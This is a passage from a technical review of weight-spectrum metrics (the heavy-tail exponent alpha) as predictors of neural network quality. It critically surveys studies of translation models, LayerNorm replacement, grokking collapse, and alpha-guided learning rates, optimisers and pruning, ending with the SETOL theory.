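Yang and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, ran the largest controlled test on language models. They trained 360 Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, width, depth and amount of data, which ranged from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs. They then compared 28 metrics with the models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

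Many of the rival metrics come from theories about the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. A network with 10% training error and 15% test error has a gap of 5 points, while one with 2% and 10% has a gap of 8 points but makes fewer mistakes on new data. Yang and colleagues found that the scale metrics mostly tracked the gap and often ranked models in the wrong order by BLEU, while shape metrics predicted BLEU better.

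Over the course of training, the decay rate of a purely exponential fit had the highest median rank correlation with BLEU of any shape metric, including alpha. The decay rate of the exponentially truncated power law came second, and that fit's power-law exponent and distance D also correlated well with BLEU. When only the amount of training data varied, several shape metrics had rank correlations close to 1.

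The success of the exponential decay rate supports the broad idea that the upper part of the spectrum carries information about quality, but an exponential has no power-law tail. Calling the decay rate a shape metric is also misleading, since it changes when the weights are rescaled. Some of its success may therefore come from the size of the weights, which the comparison was meant to separate from shape.

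How well alpha predicts quality depends on how well the models were tuned. A lower alpha went with a higher BLEU score among models with the best learning rate and depth for their amount of data, but the relationship could reverse among poorly tuned models. Adding models trained at very high learning rates produced another Simpson's paradox, and Yang and colleagues advise against letting such models bias the results. This advice is sensible for studying the theory but hard to apply in practice, because they used BLEU to identify the best-tuned models. Someone who needs a data-free metric has no test scores and can't tell whether a model is well tuned.

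Wider models tended to have a higher stable rank because their matrices were larger, so this metric failed when width varied. Varying depth was not very informative, because going from four to eight layers hardly changed the BLEU score.

### Healthier spectra, worse loss

The clearest counterexample comes from a study of LayerNorm, a step in most language models that rescales the numbers passing between layers to a standard size. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), Verma, an independent researcher, replaced LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which squeezes the numbers into a fixed range with an S-shaped curve. Verma trained GPT-2-style models of five sizes with LayerNorm and with DyT, on 1 million or 118 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia text, and measured alpha with WeightWatcher.

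With 118 million tokens, alpha favoured the wrong model at every size:

| Parameters | Average alpha, LayerNorm | Average alpha, DyT | Change in validation loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | 18.8% worse |
| 124 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | 12.8% worse |
| 354 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | 13.4% worse |
| 1.3 billion | 5.24 | 4.59 | 10.4% worse |
| 3.78 billion | 5.44 | 4.04 | 27.9% worse |

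In the largest model, 92.2% of layers with DyT had an alpha in the range Verma counts as healthy, compared with 63.6% with LayerNorm. A WeightWatcher user would therefore have picked DyT. But DyT had a worse validation loss, which measures prediction error on text held out from training. It also did worse on a separate test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the largest model got 0.4% right with DyT and 3.3% with LayerNorm.

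With only 1 million tokens, DyT lowered alpha at four of the five sizes. It reduced the loss in the two smallest models, by 27.3% and 9.6%, but slightly increased it in the next two. At 3.78 billion parameters, DyT slightly increased both alpha and the loss. The model with the lower alpha had the lower loss in three of the ten comparisons.

Verma argues that DyT imposes structure on the weights, whereas HT-SR assumes that structure emerges from learning. DyT acts as a strong regulariser, which helps when a model would otherwise memorise a tiny data set and hurts when there is enough data. This agrees with HT-SR's claim that a low alpha indicates regularisation, but contradicts its further claim that models improve with more regularisation until alpha falls to 2.

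The losses are averages over three random seeds, but the spectra come from one seed, so the smaller differences in alpha are uncertain. The models also trained for only 5,000 steps, on far less text than is normal for their size. Verma counts a layer as healthy if its alpha is below 6, but reports only 65.3% of layers as healthy in the smallest DyT model, where the average alpha is 2.76. An average that low is hardly possible if the remaining third have alphas above 6, so the healthy share probably also excludes layers with alphas below 2 or failed fits. These problems don't explain why a lower average alpha goes with a higher loss at all five sizes.

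### Replacing a layer with noise

Mason-Williams and colleagues took trained models, replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random numbers, and measured the layer's new alpha and the model's accuracy. They reasoned that if alpha reflects what a layer contributes, alpha and accuracy should change together.

The replacement was repeated ten times for each layer of GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and the image classifiers ResNet34 and ViT. The average rank correlations between alpha and performance ranged from −0.13 to 0.01. These figures are weaker evidence against alpha than they appear because, to the extent that the correlations compare random versions of the same layer, the differences in alpha are mostly noise from the fit and would not be expected to predict performance.

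A single layer's alpha is not a reliable guide to how well the model performs. In Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, the average alpha is 4.80 and the model predicts 47.7% of next tokens correctly. Randomising an attention matrix raised that layer's alpha to between 23 and 34 on average, but accuracy fell only to about 42%. In ViT, many randomised layers had alphas far above 6, yet the model kept most of its accuracy. In ResNet34, many randomised layers had alphas within the healthy range, but the model's accuracy fell to chance.

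The experiment with randomised layers in Pythia shows that alpha doesn't measure how much a model depends on a layer, which is a different property from how much structure the layer contains. People who use alpha to decide which layers to prune or retrain often need to know both. A supporter of HT-SR could fairly reply that alpha correctly identified the randomised layers as noise, and that losing 5 or 6 points of accuracy is a real loss.

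Another experiment shows a limit of any metric based on a single layer's eigenvalues. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Mason-Williams and colleagues restored one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Restoring any one of the three middle layers reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, while giving it fresh random weights reduced accuracy by about 87 points. The alphas were similar in both cases because the old and new random weights came from the same distribution. Presumably, the other layers had adapted during training to the particular random values in the original weights, which such a metric could not detect.

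They also trained digit classifiers while holding every layer's alpha within a fixed range. Networks with alphas of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all reached around 90% accuracy, so a good alpha is not necessary for learning this task. The constraint itself lowered accuracy, since ordinary training reached 96.8%. Digit recognition is also easy enough that a modest effect of alpha might not show. A metric can predict quality without causing it, so this experiment is more relevant to attempts to improve a model by changing its alpha than to diagnosis.

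### Predicting privacy leakage

Preen and Smith tested whether spectral metrics predict a different kind of quality, resistance to membership inference attacks. They trained 44 networks on small colour images and 44 on tabular data, varying the depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. The attack they ran on each network requires training 64 additional networks, so a substitute that needs less computation would be valuable to organisations that hold sensitive data.

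They measured the attack's overall success and also the share of training records it identified while wrongly accusing only one in a thousand of the others. The rank correlations were:

| Metric | Overall, images | Overall, tabular | Strict, images | Strict, tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Alpha-norm (log) | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
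| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted overall success better than the generalisation gap did. Under the strict measure, the alpha-norm had the strongest correlation on the images and came just behind stable rank on the tabular data. Plain alpha did not correlate consistently with overall success. Under the strict measure, its correlation was consistently negative, so networks with lower alphas leaked more. This fits poorly with the idea that a low alpha means less memorisation.

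Alpha did better at the practical task of flagging high-risk networks. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen risky network against a randomly chosen safe one about 75% of the time on both data sets. The generalisation gap did so 79% of the time on the tabular data but 47% on the images, slightly worse than chance. Preen and Smith did not check these results on held-out networks, and 44 networks per data set is a small sample.

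The results give little support to HT-SR as an explanation. Networks with a higher stable rank, and so supposedly less self-regularisation, were more accurate on new data, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mainly reflected network size here, since larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks. As in the contest, varying size and training settings together makes correlations hard to interpret.

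### Within a series, between layers and across architectures

The best-supported use of alpha is to compare models that share an architecture and size but differ in their data or ordinary training settings. The contest groups and the translation models support this use, as do some of Verma's results unrelated to DyT. In all ten comparisons, across five sizes and two kinds of normalisation, the model trained on 118 million tokens had a lower average alpha than the one trained on 1 million. With LayerNorm at 64 million parameters, for instance, alpha fell from 5.37 to 4.18 and validation loss from 9.38 to 3.63. This is useful independent support, although a hundredfold difference in data is a very easy test.

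The evidence that alpha tracks model quality is weaker when models differ in size. Between Verma's LayerNorm models with 64 million and 1.3 billion parameters, both trained on 118 million tokens, the loss improved from 3.63 to 3.35 while alpha rose from 4.18 to 5.24. Weighted alpha often predicts quality better across models of different depths, but much of its predictive power then comes from the magnitude of the weights. A change to the training method that directly affects the spectrum, as DyT seems to, can break the link between alpha and quality even when everything else stays the same.

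For an individual layer, a low alpha is decent evidence that its weights are not just noise. Among the 10,000 untrained 512 by 512 layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues generated, the median alpha was 9.0 and the lowest was 3.5. About 17% fell between 2 and 6, the range usually considered healthy, but an alpha of 2.5 in a layer of this shape would be very unlikely to arise by chance. These reference values differ for other shapes because the aspect ratio biases alpha. If two trained layers have alphas of 2.5 and 3.5, the difference is much harder to interpret and doesn't show which layer is more important to the model.

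Comparisons across architectures have almost no support. Martin and colleagues themselves urged caution, having found that alpha stayed near 2 through most of a deep ResNet, rose steadily through the convolutional layers of VGG and jumped around in DenseNet. The averages that Mason-Williams and colleagues report for five unmodified models run against the theory:

| Model | Task | Average alpha | Accuracy |
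|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | ImageNet | 3.38 | 73.3% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 4.29 | 79.1% |
| GPT-2 | Next token, Wikipedia text | 3.87 | 39.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Next token, Wikipedia text | 4.01 | 43.9% |
| Pythia-1B | Next token, Wikipedia text | 4.80 | 47.7% |

On both tasks, the more accurate models have higher alphas. Five models are too few to establish a trend, the difference between the two GPT-2 models is within the margin of error, and Pythia uses a different tokenizer. But choosing the model with the lower average alpha would have meant choosing the weaker one, both between ResNet34 and ViT and between GPT-2 and Pythia.

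The biggest gap is the lack of independent evidence on current large language models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia-1B is tiny by today's standards, and Verma's largest model was trained only briefly. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues described tail-based metrics as surprisingly strong predictors of quality, but they cited Martin and colleagues for image models and Yang and colleagues for language models, both from the group that developed the theory. A convincing replication would require fixing the fitting method in advance and testing, across many recent open-weight models, whether alpha predicts benchmark scores better than parameter count and the amount of training data do.

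## Following the exponent during training and acting on it

Measuring each layer's alpha at every saved checkpoint, rather than only in the finished model, lets someone look for problems before training ends. This avoids some of the hardest comparisons, since the architecture, the data and the shape of each matrix stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Some methods also use alpha to adjust the training itself.

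### What to log at each checkpoint

Alpha is hard to interpret on its own, because the fit may have changed even if the layer hasn't. A useful log has five numbers per layer: alpha, the distance D, the cutoff, the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff and the largest eigenvalue. Saving all the eigenvalues is better still, because anyone can then redo the fit with a different cutoff. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the eigenvalues take up 16 kilobytes, compared with 64 megabytes for the weights.

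Measuring the exponents takes little computation. Finding the eigenvalues of one such matrix takes roughly 0.2 trillion operations. A typical language model with 7 billion parameters has 224 matrices of about this size or somewhat larger, so the total is below 100 trillion operations, less than a thousandth of those in one training step on four million tokens. The measurements take a larger share of the running time, because eigenvalue routines use graphics chips inefficiently and the cutoff search takes additional time. In small experiments, that share can be large. One digit-recognition run in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* lasted about 11 hours, much of it spent on saving the measures.

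To separate a real change from a jump of the cutoff, one can refit the new eigenvalues with the old cutoff. The change in alpha then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\alpha = \underbrace{\alpha_{\text{new}}(\text{old cutoff}) - \alpha_{\text{old}}(\text{old cutoff})}_{\text{change in the spectrum}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{\text{new}}(\text{new cutoff}) - \alpha_{\text{new}}(\text{old cutoff})}_{\text{effect of moving the cutoff}}.$$

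The toy layer's alpha rose from 2.32 to 3.07 between two checkpoints. The change in the spectrum contributed 0.09 of that rise, and the moving cutoff contributed 0.66. If the weights grow between checkpoints, the old cutoff has to grow with them. A simple way to scale the cutoff is to keep the same number of tail eigenvalues.

The other logged numbers help to explain what happened:

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
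|---|---|
| Alpha and the tail count jump together; a refit with the old cutoff barely moves | The search switched to another cutoff |
| Alpha drifts steadily while the tail count stays the same | The slope of the tail is changing |
| Alpha falls and only the largest eigenvalue has grown | An outlier; refit without it |
| D rises while the tail count stays the same | The tail is becoming less like a power law |
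| The cutoff and the largest eigenvalue grow by the same factor; alpha stays the same | The weights are growing |

A drift in alpha can be meaningful even when it is smaller than the standard error. With 100 tail eigenvalues and an alpha of 2.5, the standard error is 0.15, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their weights and therefore most of their noise, so a steady fall of 0.1 over ten checkpoints may well be real. A jump of 0.3 that reverses at the next checkpoint is probably noise.

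### Ten million steps on a thousand digits

The most detailed record of alpha over a long run comes from experiments on grokking, the delayed jump in performance on new data. Prakash and Martin trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 per digit. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, but turned weight decay off in the main runs. They multiplied the initial weights by 8, which delays generalisation.

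The network fits its training digits by about 100,000 steps but still does poorly on test digits. Test accuracy peaks near a million steps and then declines to about 50% at ten million, while training accuracy stays almost perfect. They call this decline anti-grokking. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* gives these averages for the runs without weight decay, including counts of correlation traps (outliers that survive shuffling):

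| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Low | At its peak | About 50% |
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Correlation traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Correlation traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this network alpha distinguishes memorisation from the later collapse, which training accuracy can't do. The weight norm and three other measures from research on grokking didn't clearly mark the collapse. But the values fit the theory less well than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an average alpha of about 2 when test accuracy peaks, but the table gives 2.9. The alpha of 0.9 can't come from the standard formula, which always gives a value above 1, though a fit that fully accounts for an upper limit could produce it.

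The same paper describes an alpha below 2 as foreshadowing the collapse and also as appearing just after it. Martin later plotted alpha and the trap count on one time axis. The trap count rises above zero as test accuracy starts to fall, around a million steps, and the average alpha drops below 2 only afterwards, too late to warn of the decline. Martin attributes the delay to the traps, which distort the power-law fit. The traps appeared earlier than the low alpha, and one spectrum from just before the collapse already contains one, but they preceded the fall in test accuracy by a short time at best.

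Prakash and Martin report ten runs of the digit network and two runs of each of two small transformers. One transformer learns addition modulo a fixed number, and the other, a GPT-2-style model, infers two-step facts from an artificial knowledge graph. Traps appeared in all three tasks as test accuracy fell. Alpha was less consistent. In the addition model it rose during the collapse, to 3.14 in one layer, so checking for alpha below 2 would not have detected the collapse.

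### What the traps do

Several checks suggest that the traps are not an artifact of the set-up. Changing the scale of the initial weights changed when events happened but not their order. With weight decay of 0.01, the first layer ended with two traps instead of an average of 7.5, and test accuracy fell less.

According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, traps cause a large shift in the average weight. But in a later control, subtracting each layer's average lowered the total number of traps only from 38.2 to 36.4, so a shifted average accounts for few of them. Large individual weights account for more, since setting the largest weights to zero, as many as there were traps, reduced the total to 22.8, a drop of 40%.

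To find out which traps matter, Prakash and Martin remove one at a time, feed the network random inputs instead of real data, and score each trap by how much the outputs change. Across the three tasks, the score had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 with the change in test error. One still needs labelled data to tell whether removing a trap helps or hurts, because the score only measures the effect on the outputs.

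They also continued training a collapsed digit network while removing its traps, and test accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.5%. Accuracy reached 50.8% with ordinary continued training and 58.9% with the largest weights removed. This is good evidence that the traps did some of the damage, although removing the largest weights, which is simpler, achieved about 60% of the recovery.

### The warning on larger models

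Nobody seems to have shown that either signal predicts a decline in a large model. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have many layers with alphas below 2 and many traps, but Prakash and Martin write that the effect on generalisation "remains to be tested". There is also no public series of checkpoints that would show whether performance got worse during training.

The digit experiment repeats its data far more than is normal in practice. Its batches hold 200 images, so five steps make one pass through the training set. Test accuracy peaked after 200,000 passes, and the run ended after two million. Language models usually see most of their text once or a few times.

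Alpha can give false alarms even on digits. In a separate test, Martin trained a three-layer network on the ordinary MNIST digit set with AdamW. The first layer's alpha dropped below 2 almost at once and stayed there while accuracy kept improving. A low alpha is therefore a reason to check held-out data, but not a good reason to stop training.

### From alpha to a learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Most training runs use the same rate for every layer. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed TempBalance, a method that sets each layer's rate according to its alpha. They reasoned that a layer with a high alpha has learned less than the others and needs larger steps. They recomputed the alphas after each epoch while training image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG, and reported better test accuracy than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

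The rule is a straight line from the lowest alpha in the network to the highest:

$$\eta_i = \eta\left[s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{\alpha_i - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}\right].$$

Here η is the global rate, and s₁ and s₂ are the smallest and largest multipliers. In 2026, He and colleagues adapted the method to language models with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 5. With these settings and a global rate of 0.001, three layers with alphas of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 get rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005.

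Three layers with alphas of 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2, all badly trained according to HT-SR, would get the same three rates as layers with alphas of 2.000, 2.006 and 2.012, which are practically identical. The rule always spreads the rates over the full range, so when the layers are already balanced, it spreads them according to noise. It doesn't use the value 2. A gain from this method can show that differences in alpha carry useful information about layers, but not that any particular alpha is best.

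To adapt the method to language models, He and colleagues fix the embedding and output layers at the highest rate, because the alphas of these layers are so large that they would compress the scale for all the others. If an embedding had an alpha of 11 and the remaining layers ranged from 2.1 to 3.0, the layer at 3.0 would get only 1.4 times the global rate. They also move each layer to its new rate gradually over 50 steps, since sudden changes caused spikes.

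Finally, they recompute the alphas every 100 steps, but only during the first fifth of training, after which the alphas change little. With their batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 100 steps cover about 52 million tokens (the paper gives 5.2 million, which seems to be a mistake).

### The gains in language models

The baseline is AdamW with one rate for all layers, which He and colleagues tuned over a grid:

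| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, one rate | Perplexity, rates by alpha | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 1.5 billion | 21.94 | 20.30 | 7.5% |
| 135 million | 3 billion | 17.86 | 17.03 | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 12.96 | 12.71 | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 1.8% |
| 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 0.3% |

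The improvement in the 135-million-parameter model is much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was only about 0.05 in perplexity with a single rate. A higher average rate doesn't fully explain the improvement, because doubling the single rate to 0.002 raised perplexity to 18.1, and using a rate of 0.005 for every layer raised it to 70.8.

Average accuracy on seven tests of common-sense reasoning rose from 47.1% to 49.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 48.6% to 50.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The method also helped with a different optimiser, Muon, and in a small image classifier.

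In the last row of the table, where the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on five times as much text, the perplexity gain almost disappeared and the accuracy gain shrank to 0.7 points. This is consistent with the method speeding up early learning more than it improves the final model. In two of the smaller models, the method matched training with a single rate on 1.5 times as many tokens. Companies train their models on far more text per parameter than most of these runs used, so the last row may be the best guide to what they would gain.

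### Is it alpha or the type of layer?

Several variations of the method test whether alpha itself is responsible. These are the perplexities for the model with 135 million parameters:

| Rule for the learning rates | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Highest rates for the lowest alphas | 27.18 |
| Random assignment | 17.97 |
| One rate for all layers | 17.86 |
| TempBalance | 17.19 |
| Full method, but with sudden changes of rate | 17.18 |
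| Rates proportional to the square root of alpha | 17.16 |
| Full method | 17.03 |

Random learning rates don't help and inverting the rates makes results much worse, so the ordering by alpha is informative. He and colleagues also replaced alpha with the size of the gradient, the total size of the weights or the largest singular value, and alpha gave the lowest perplexity in both models they tested. LARS and LAMB, two older methods that set rates from the ratio of weight size to gradient size, did worse than a single rate, with perplexities of 32.78 and 18.59.

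These comparisons are useful but omit a simpler baseline, which is to use fixed multipliers for each type of layer, such as one for attention and five for feed-forward layers. The first measurement is made before training, when the feed-forward matrices have higher alphas than the attention matrices only because of their shapes. At that point the formula gives the attention layers the global rate and the feed-forward layers about five times that rate.

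The closest the paper comes to such a baseline is a method that sets fixed ratios according to how sharply the loss curves in each type of layer. Its perplexity was 18.54, worse than with a single rate. Because its ratios come from a different principle, this result doesn't show how well fixed ratios similar to those from alpha would perform.

Another test removed the feed-forward layers, and perplexity still fell from 22.80 to 22.23. All the attention matrices have the same shape, so the shape bias can't explain differences between them. If the embeddings kept their fivefold rate in this test, though, they may account for part of the gain.

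The square-root rule's results raise the same suspicion. For alphas between 2 and 3, the rule varies the rates by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with 5 for the full method, yet it achieved more than four fifths of the full method's improvement. Either small differences in rate between layers matter a lot, or much of the gain comes from something else that the two versions share.

The measurements may not need to be frequent either. The 135-million-parameter run has about 5,700 steps, so measuring every 100 steps during the first fifth of the run means about a dozen measurements. Measuring every 500 steps, which would mean only three measurements, also gave competitive results. Multipliers set once might therefore work nearly as well.

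It's also unclear whether the improvement comes from balancing alpha across layers. At a global learning rate of 0.0007, the method barely reduced the standard deviation of alpha across layers, from 0.34 to 0.32, but lowered perplexity from 18.8 to 17.3. At 0.001, the standard deviation fell much more, from 0.33 to 0.25, but perplexity fell by only 0.9. Much of the benefit at low global rates probably comes from larger steps, since the method never sets a rate below the global one.

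### Weight decay and pruning

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW, as software usually implements it, multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so in a layer with five times the learning rate, decay also shrinks the weights five times as fast. Layer-wise learning rates therefore change both the size of the gradient updates and the strength of the decay.

AlphaDecay (2025) changes only the weight decay, making it stronger in layers with higher alphas. In the comparison by He and colleagues, AlphaDecay lowered perplexity from 17.86 to 17.35 in the 135-million-parameter model, about 60% of the improvement from their own learning-rate method. In the 60-million-parameter model, it achieved only about a fifth of that method's improvement. Some of the benefit of the learning-rate method could therefore come from weight decay, but the share seems to vary with the model.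 Di He led both studies, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

AlphaPruning, a 2024 method that Mahoney co-wrote, uses alpha after training. It shrinks a model by deleting more weights from layers with high alphas, on the assumption that those layers have learned less. This is a fairly direct test of alpha, because anyone can measure the damage right after deletion. But what matters for pruning is how much the model depends on a layer, and alpha was a poor guide to that when Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced layers with noise. As with learning rates, good results from AlphaPruning would support using alpha to rank layers within one model, but not a target value for alpha.

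### Heavier-tailed updates

HTMuon changes the optimiser in a way that should produce heavier tails, without measuring alpha. It modifies Muon, which sets all the singular values of each weight matrix's update to about one, so every direction gets an equally large step. Pang and colleagues argue that this suppresses heavy tails in the weights and gives too much influence to directions that contain mostly noise. HTMuon instead raises each singular value to the power p, normally 0.125. Singular values of 100, 1 and 0.01 become 1.78, 1 and 0.56, so directions with larger singular values still get modestly larger steps. Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

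| Model | Perplexity, Muon | Perplexity, HTMuon |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 60 million parameters | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| LLaMA, 135 million | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| LLaMA, 350 million | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion (HTMuon at every fifth step) | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT-2 small | 22.46 | 22.20 |

The gains are clear in the two smallest models but close to zero at 350 million parameters. The full method needs a singular value decomposition of every matrix at every step. Using a faster approximation every fifth step added about 6% to the smallest model's training time and kept roughly a third of its gain. For the next smallest model, it added about 11% and kept roughly a quarter.

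Alpha fell in most layers, as intended. But the total size of the weights and their largest singular values fell too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alpha. The improvement could also come from weaker steps in noisy directions rather than from changes in the weight spectrum. A variant that forces the update's singular values to follow a fixed power law beat Muon but did worse than HTMuon. This suggests that a heavy-tailed update helps, and that keeping the information in the original singular values helps more.

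Part of the motivation for HTMuon is a comparison in which COSMOS, another optimiser, had lower alphas and lower perplexity than Muon. But the later results imply that, after tuning, COSMOS has perplexities of about 28.95 and 22.29, slightly worse than Muon in both models.

The view that Muon's lighter tails are a weakness also sits awkwardly with Martin's digit experiments. After 20 epochs, the first two layers had alphas near 4 with Muon, while AdamW had pushed the first layer below 2. Muon reached high accuracy sooner, and the two ended up in a similar range. Over 500 epochs, all of Muon's alphas drifted slowly towards 2, which Martin counts in its favour. (The first layer's alphas come from different fit settings for the two optimisers, so the comparison isn't exact.)

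### Pushing alpha towards 2

WW-PGD, which Martin introduced in November 2026, acts on the exponent directly. After each epoch of ordinary training, it moves a layer's largest eigenvalues towards a pattern in which the kth eigenvalue is the largest divided by k. In a long tail, this pattern has an alpha of 2. The reshaping preserves the product of these eigenvalues, and the method then averages the reshaped matrix with the original.

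The toy layer's five largest eigenvalues are 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4, and their targets are about 16.9, 8.5, 5.6, 4.2 and 3.4. With Martin's settings, one correction moves the eigenvalues roughly a quarter of the way to these targets on a logarithmic scale.

Martin tested WW-PGD on a three-layer digit network in five runs of 35 epochs. The alphas moved towards 2 in all layers, much faster than with Muon, but test accuracy was similar to or slightly below that of AdamW alone. If an alpha of 2 caused good generalisation, moving every layer closer to it should have helped. The task may be too easy to reveal a benefit, but the main experiment shows only that the method can change alpha without reducing accuracy much. Preliminary runs also suggest that WW-PGD can restore test accuracy in one of the collapsed digit networks. That would be more impressive, but it needs a comparison with simpler repairs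 such as removing the largest weights.

Another approach adds the exponent to the quantity that training minimises. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, use weighted alpha as a penalty:

$$\text{loss} + c\sum_l \alpha_l \ln \lambda_{\max,l}.$$

They compute alpha with the Hill estimator from the largest half of the eigenvalues. A constant penalty can restrain the network too much, so they also try penalties that fade over time or switch off once weighted alpha is low enough.

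The penalty is a poor way to target the tail, because training can lower it by shrinking the weights. Halving every weight in a layer with an alpha of 3 reduces the penalty by 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2, and leaves alpha unchanged. If the largest eigenvalue drops below 1, its logarithm becomes negative, and raising alpha then lowers the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues report that all their heavy-tailed penalties improved a three-layer network on two image data sets, compared with no regularisation. Weighted alpha was not the best on either. A penalty on stable rank worked best for small colour images. For handwritten Japanese characters, the best penalty was a term that shrinks as the largest eigenvalue grows, whereas weighted alpha penalises such growth. Since penalties that push the largest eigenvalue in opposite directions both helped, the results provide little evidence about which spectrum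 is best.

### When alpha becomes a target

In ordinary training, a low alpha is some evidence that a layer has learned correlations in the data, if those correlations produce the heavy tail. WW-PGD produces the tail by changing the eigenvalues directly, so an alpha near 2 afterwards mostly confirms that the correction worked. Any link between alpha and quality that earlier studies found in ordinary networks needs to be tested again in networks trained with WW-PGD.

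Two results already give reason to doubt that the link between alpha and performance still holds. Verma's language models with Dynamic Tanh had lower alphas but higher losses when trained on enough data. Mason-Williams and colleagues forced alpha into fixed ranges and got about the same accuracy whether the range was 2 to 6 or 18 to 20.

Layer-wise learning rates interfere less with the spectrum because they affect it only through the size of the steps. Even so, He and colleagues found that alpha fell in every type of layer, including the attention layers, which the method treats as already well trained. In one attention matrix it fell from 2.01 to 1.68. Kothapalli and colleagues showed in small networks that larger steps can make tails heavier on their own, so the lower alphas are not independent proof of better training. The lower perplexity is much better evidence. Held-out loss is therefore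 a better way to judge such a method than alpha, which is best treated as one of the method's settings.

WW-PGD could test more directly whether an alpha of 2 is special. Its target for the k-th largest eigenvalue is the largest eigenvalue divided by k to the power q, which gives an alpha of 1 + 1/q. Martin's experiments use q = 1, so they aim for an alpha of 2. Setting q to 1/2 or 1/3 would aim for 3 or 4 with everything else unchanged. If those networks generalised as well as the q = 1 networks on a task harder than digit classification, the case for a target of 2 would be weak.

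## Proposed explanations of the link to quality

HT-SR started from observations and didn't explain why a layer's spectrum should be related to accuracy on new data, or why an alpha of 2 should be best. In 2025 and 2026, Martin, Mahoney and their collaborators proposed several explanations. These rest on different assumptions, and some imply a single best alpha while others don't. The people who proposed the explanations have also run nearly all the tests of them so far.

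### A student that resembles the trained layer

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) adapts a model that physicists used in the 1990s to study simple networks. In the model, a fixed "teacher" network labels examples, and a "student" network of the same design learns from them. The more the student's weights overlap with the teacher's, the better the student predicts the teacher's labels for new examples.

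In *SETOL*, Martin and Christopher Hinrichs take the trained layer as the teacher, T. The students are all the matrices S whose spectra have the same general form as T's. A student's overlap with the teacher is SᵀT/N. The layer's squared quality is the sum of the squared entries of this overlap, averaged over the students, with more weight on those that make smaller errors. The network's accuracy is roughly the product of its layers' qualities.

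For a very wide layer, the average depends on the teacher only through its eigenvalues:

$$\text{quality}^2 \approx \sum_{i\,:\,\lambda_i \ge \lambda_c}\ \int_{\lambda_c}^{\lambda_i} R(z)\,dz.$$

The sum covers the eigenvalues above a cutoff λ_c, and R is the R-transform, a function that encodes the moments of a spectrum. The result contains neither the data nor the eigenvectors, so this step would justify metrics that use only the spectrum. With particular choices of R and further approximations, the formula leads to alpha and weighted alpha.

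The derivation makes strong simplifications. It treats the layers as independent, which *SETOL* describes as a mathematical convenience, and it assumes a high temperature, which roughly means that the training examples constrain the student only weakly. R also has to be chosen to suit the tail, and this freedom makes it easier to fit the theory to a metric that already works than to use it to predict a new one.

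### When the logarithms sum to zero

The derivation replaces the average over students with an average over their correlation matrices. For this change of variables to preserve volume, the retained eigenvalues must multiply to one, so their logarithms must sum to zero:

$$\sum_{i\,:\,\lambda_i \ge \lambda_c} \ln \lambda_i = 0.$$

*SETOL* compares this to one step of the renormalisation group, a method from physics that removes fine detail from a system while keeping its large-scale behaviour. The condition also gives a cutoff without a power-law fit.

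The sum depends on the scale of the weights, so Martin first normalises the eigenvalues by dividing them by their mean. The condition then requires the geometric mean of the retained eigenvalues to equal the ordinary mean of the whole spectrum. The toy layer's ten eigenvalues have a mean of 4.65. Adding the logarithms of the normalised eigenvalues from the largest down gives 0.61 after seven and −0.14 after eight. The condition therefore keeps about eight eigenvalues, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov search kept all ten.

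SETOL predicts that the two cutoffs coincide in an ideally trained layer, and HT-SR predicts that such a layer has an alpha of 2. *SETOL* tests this on a three-layer network and on pretrained models, and reports that the cutoffs generally converge as alpha approaches 2. There are exceptions, including layers with an alpha near 2 but a large gap between the cutoffs.

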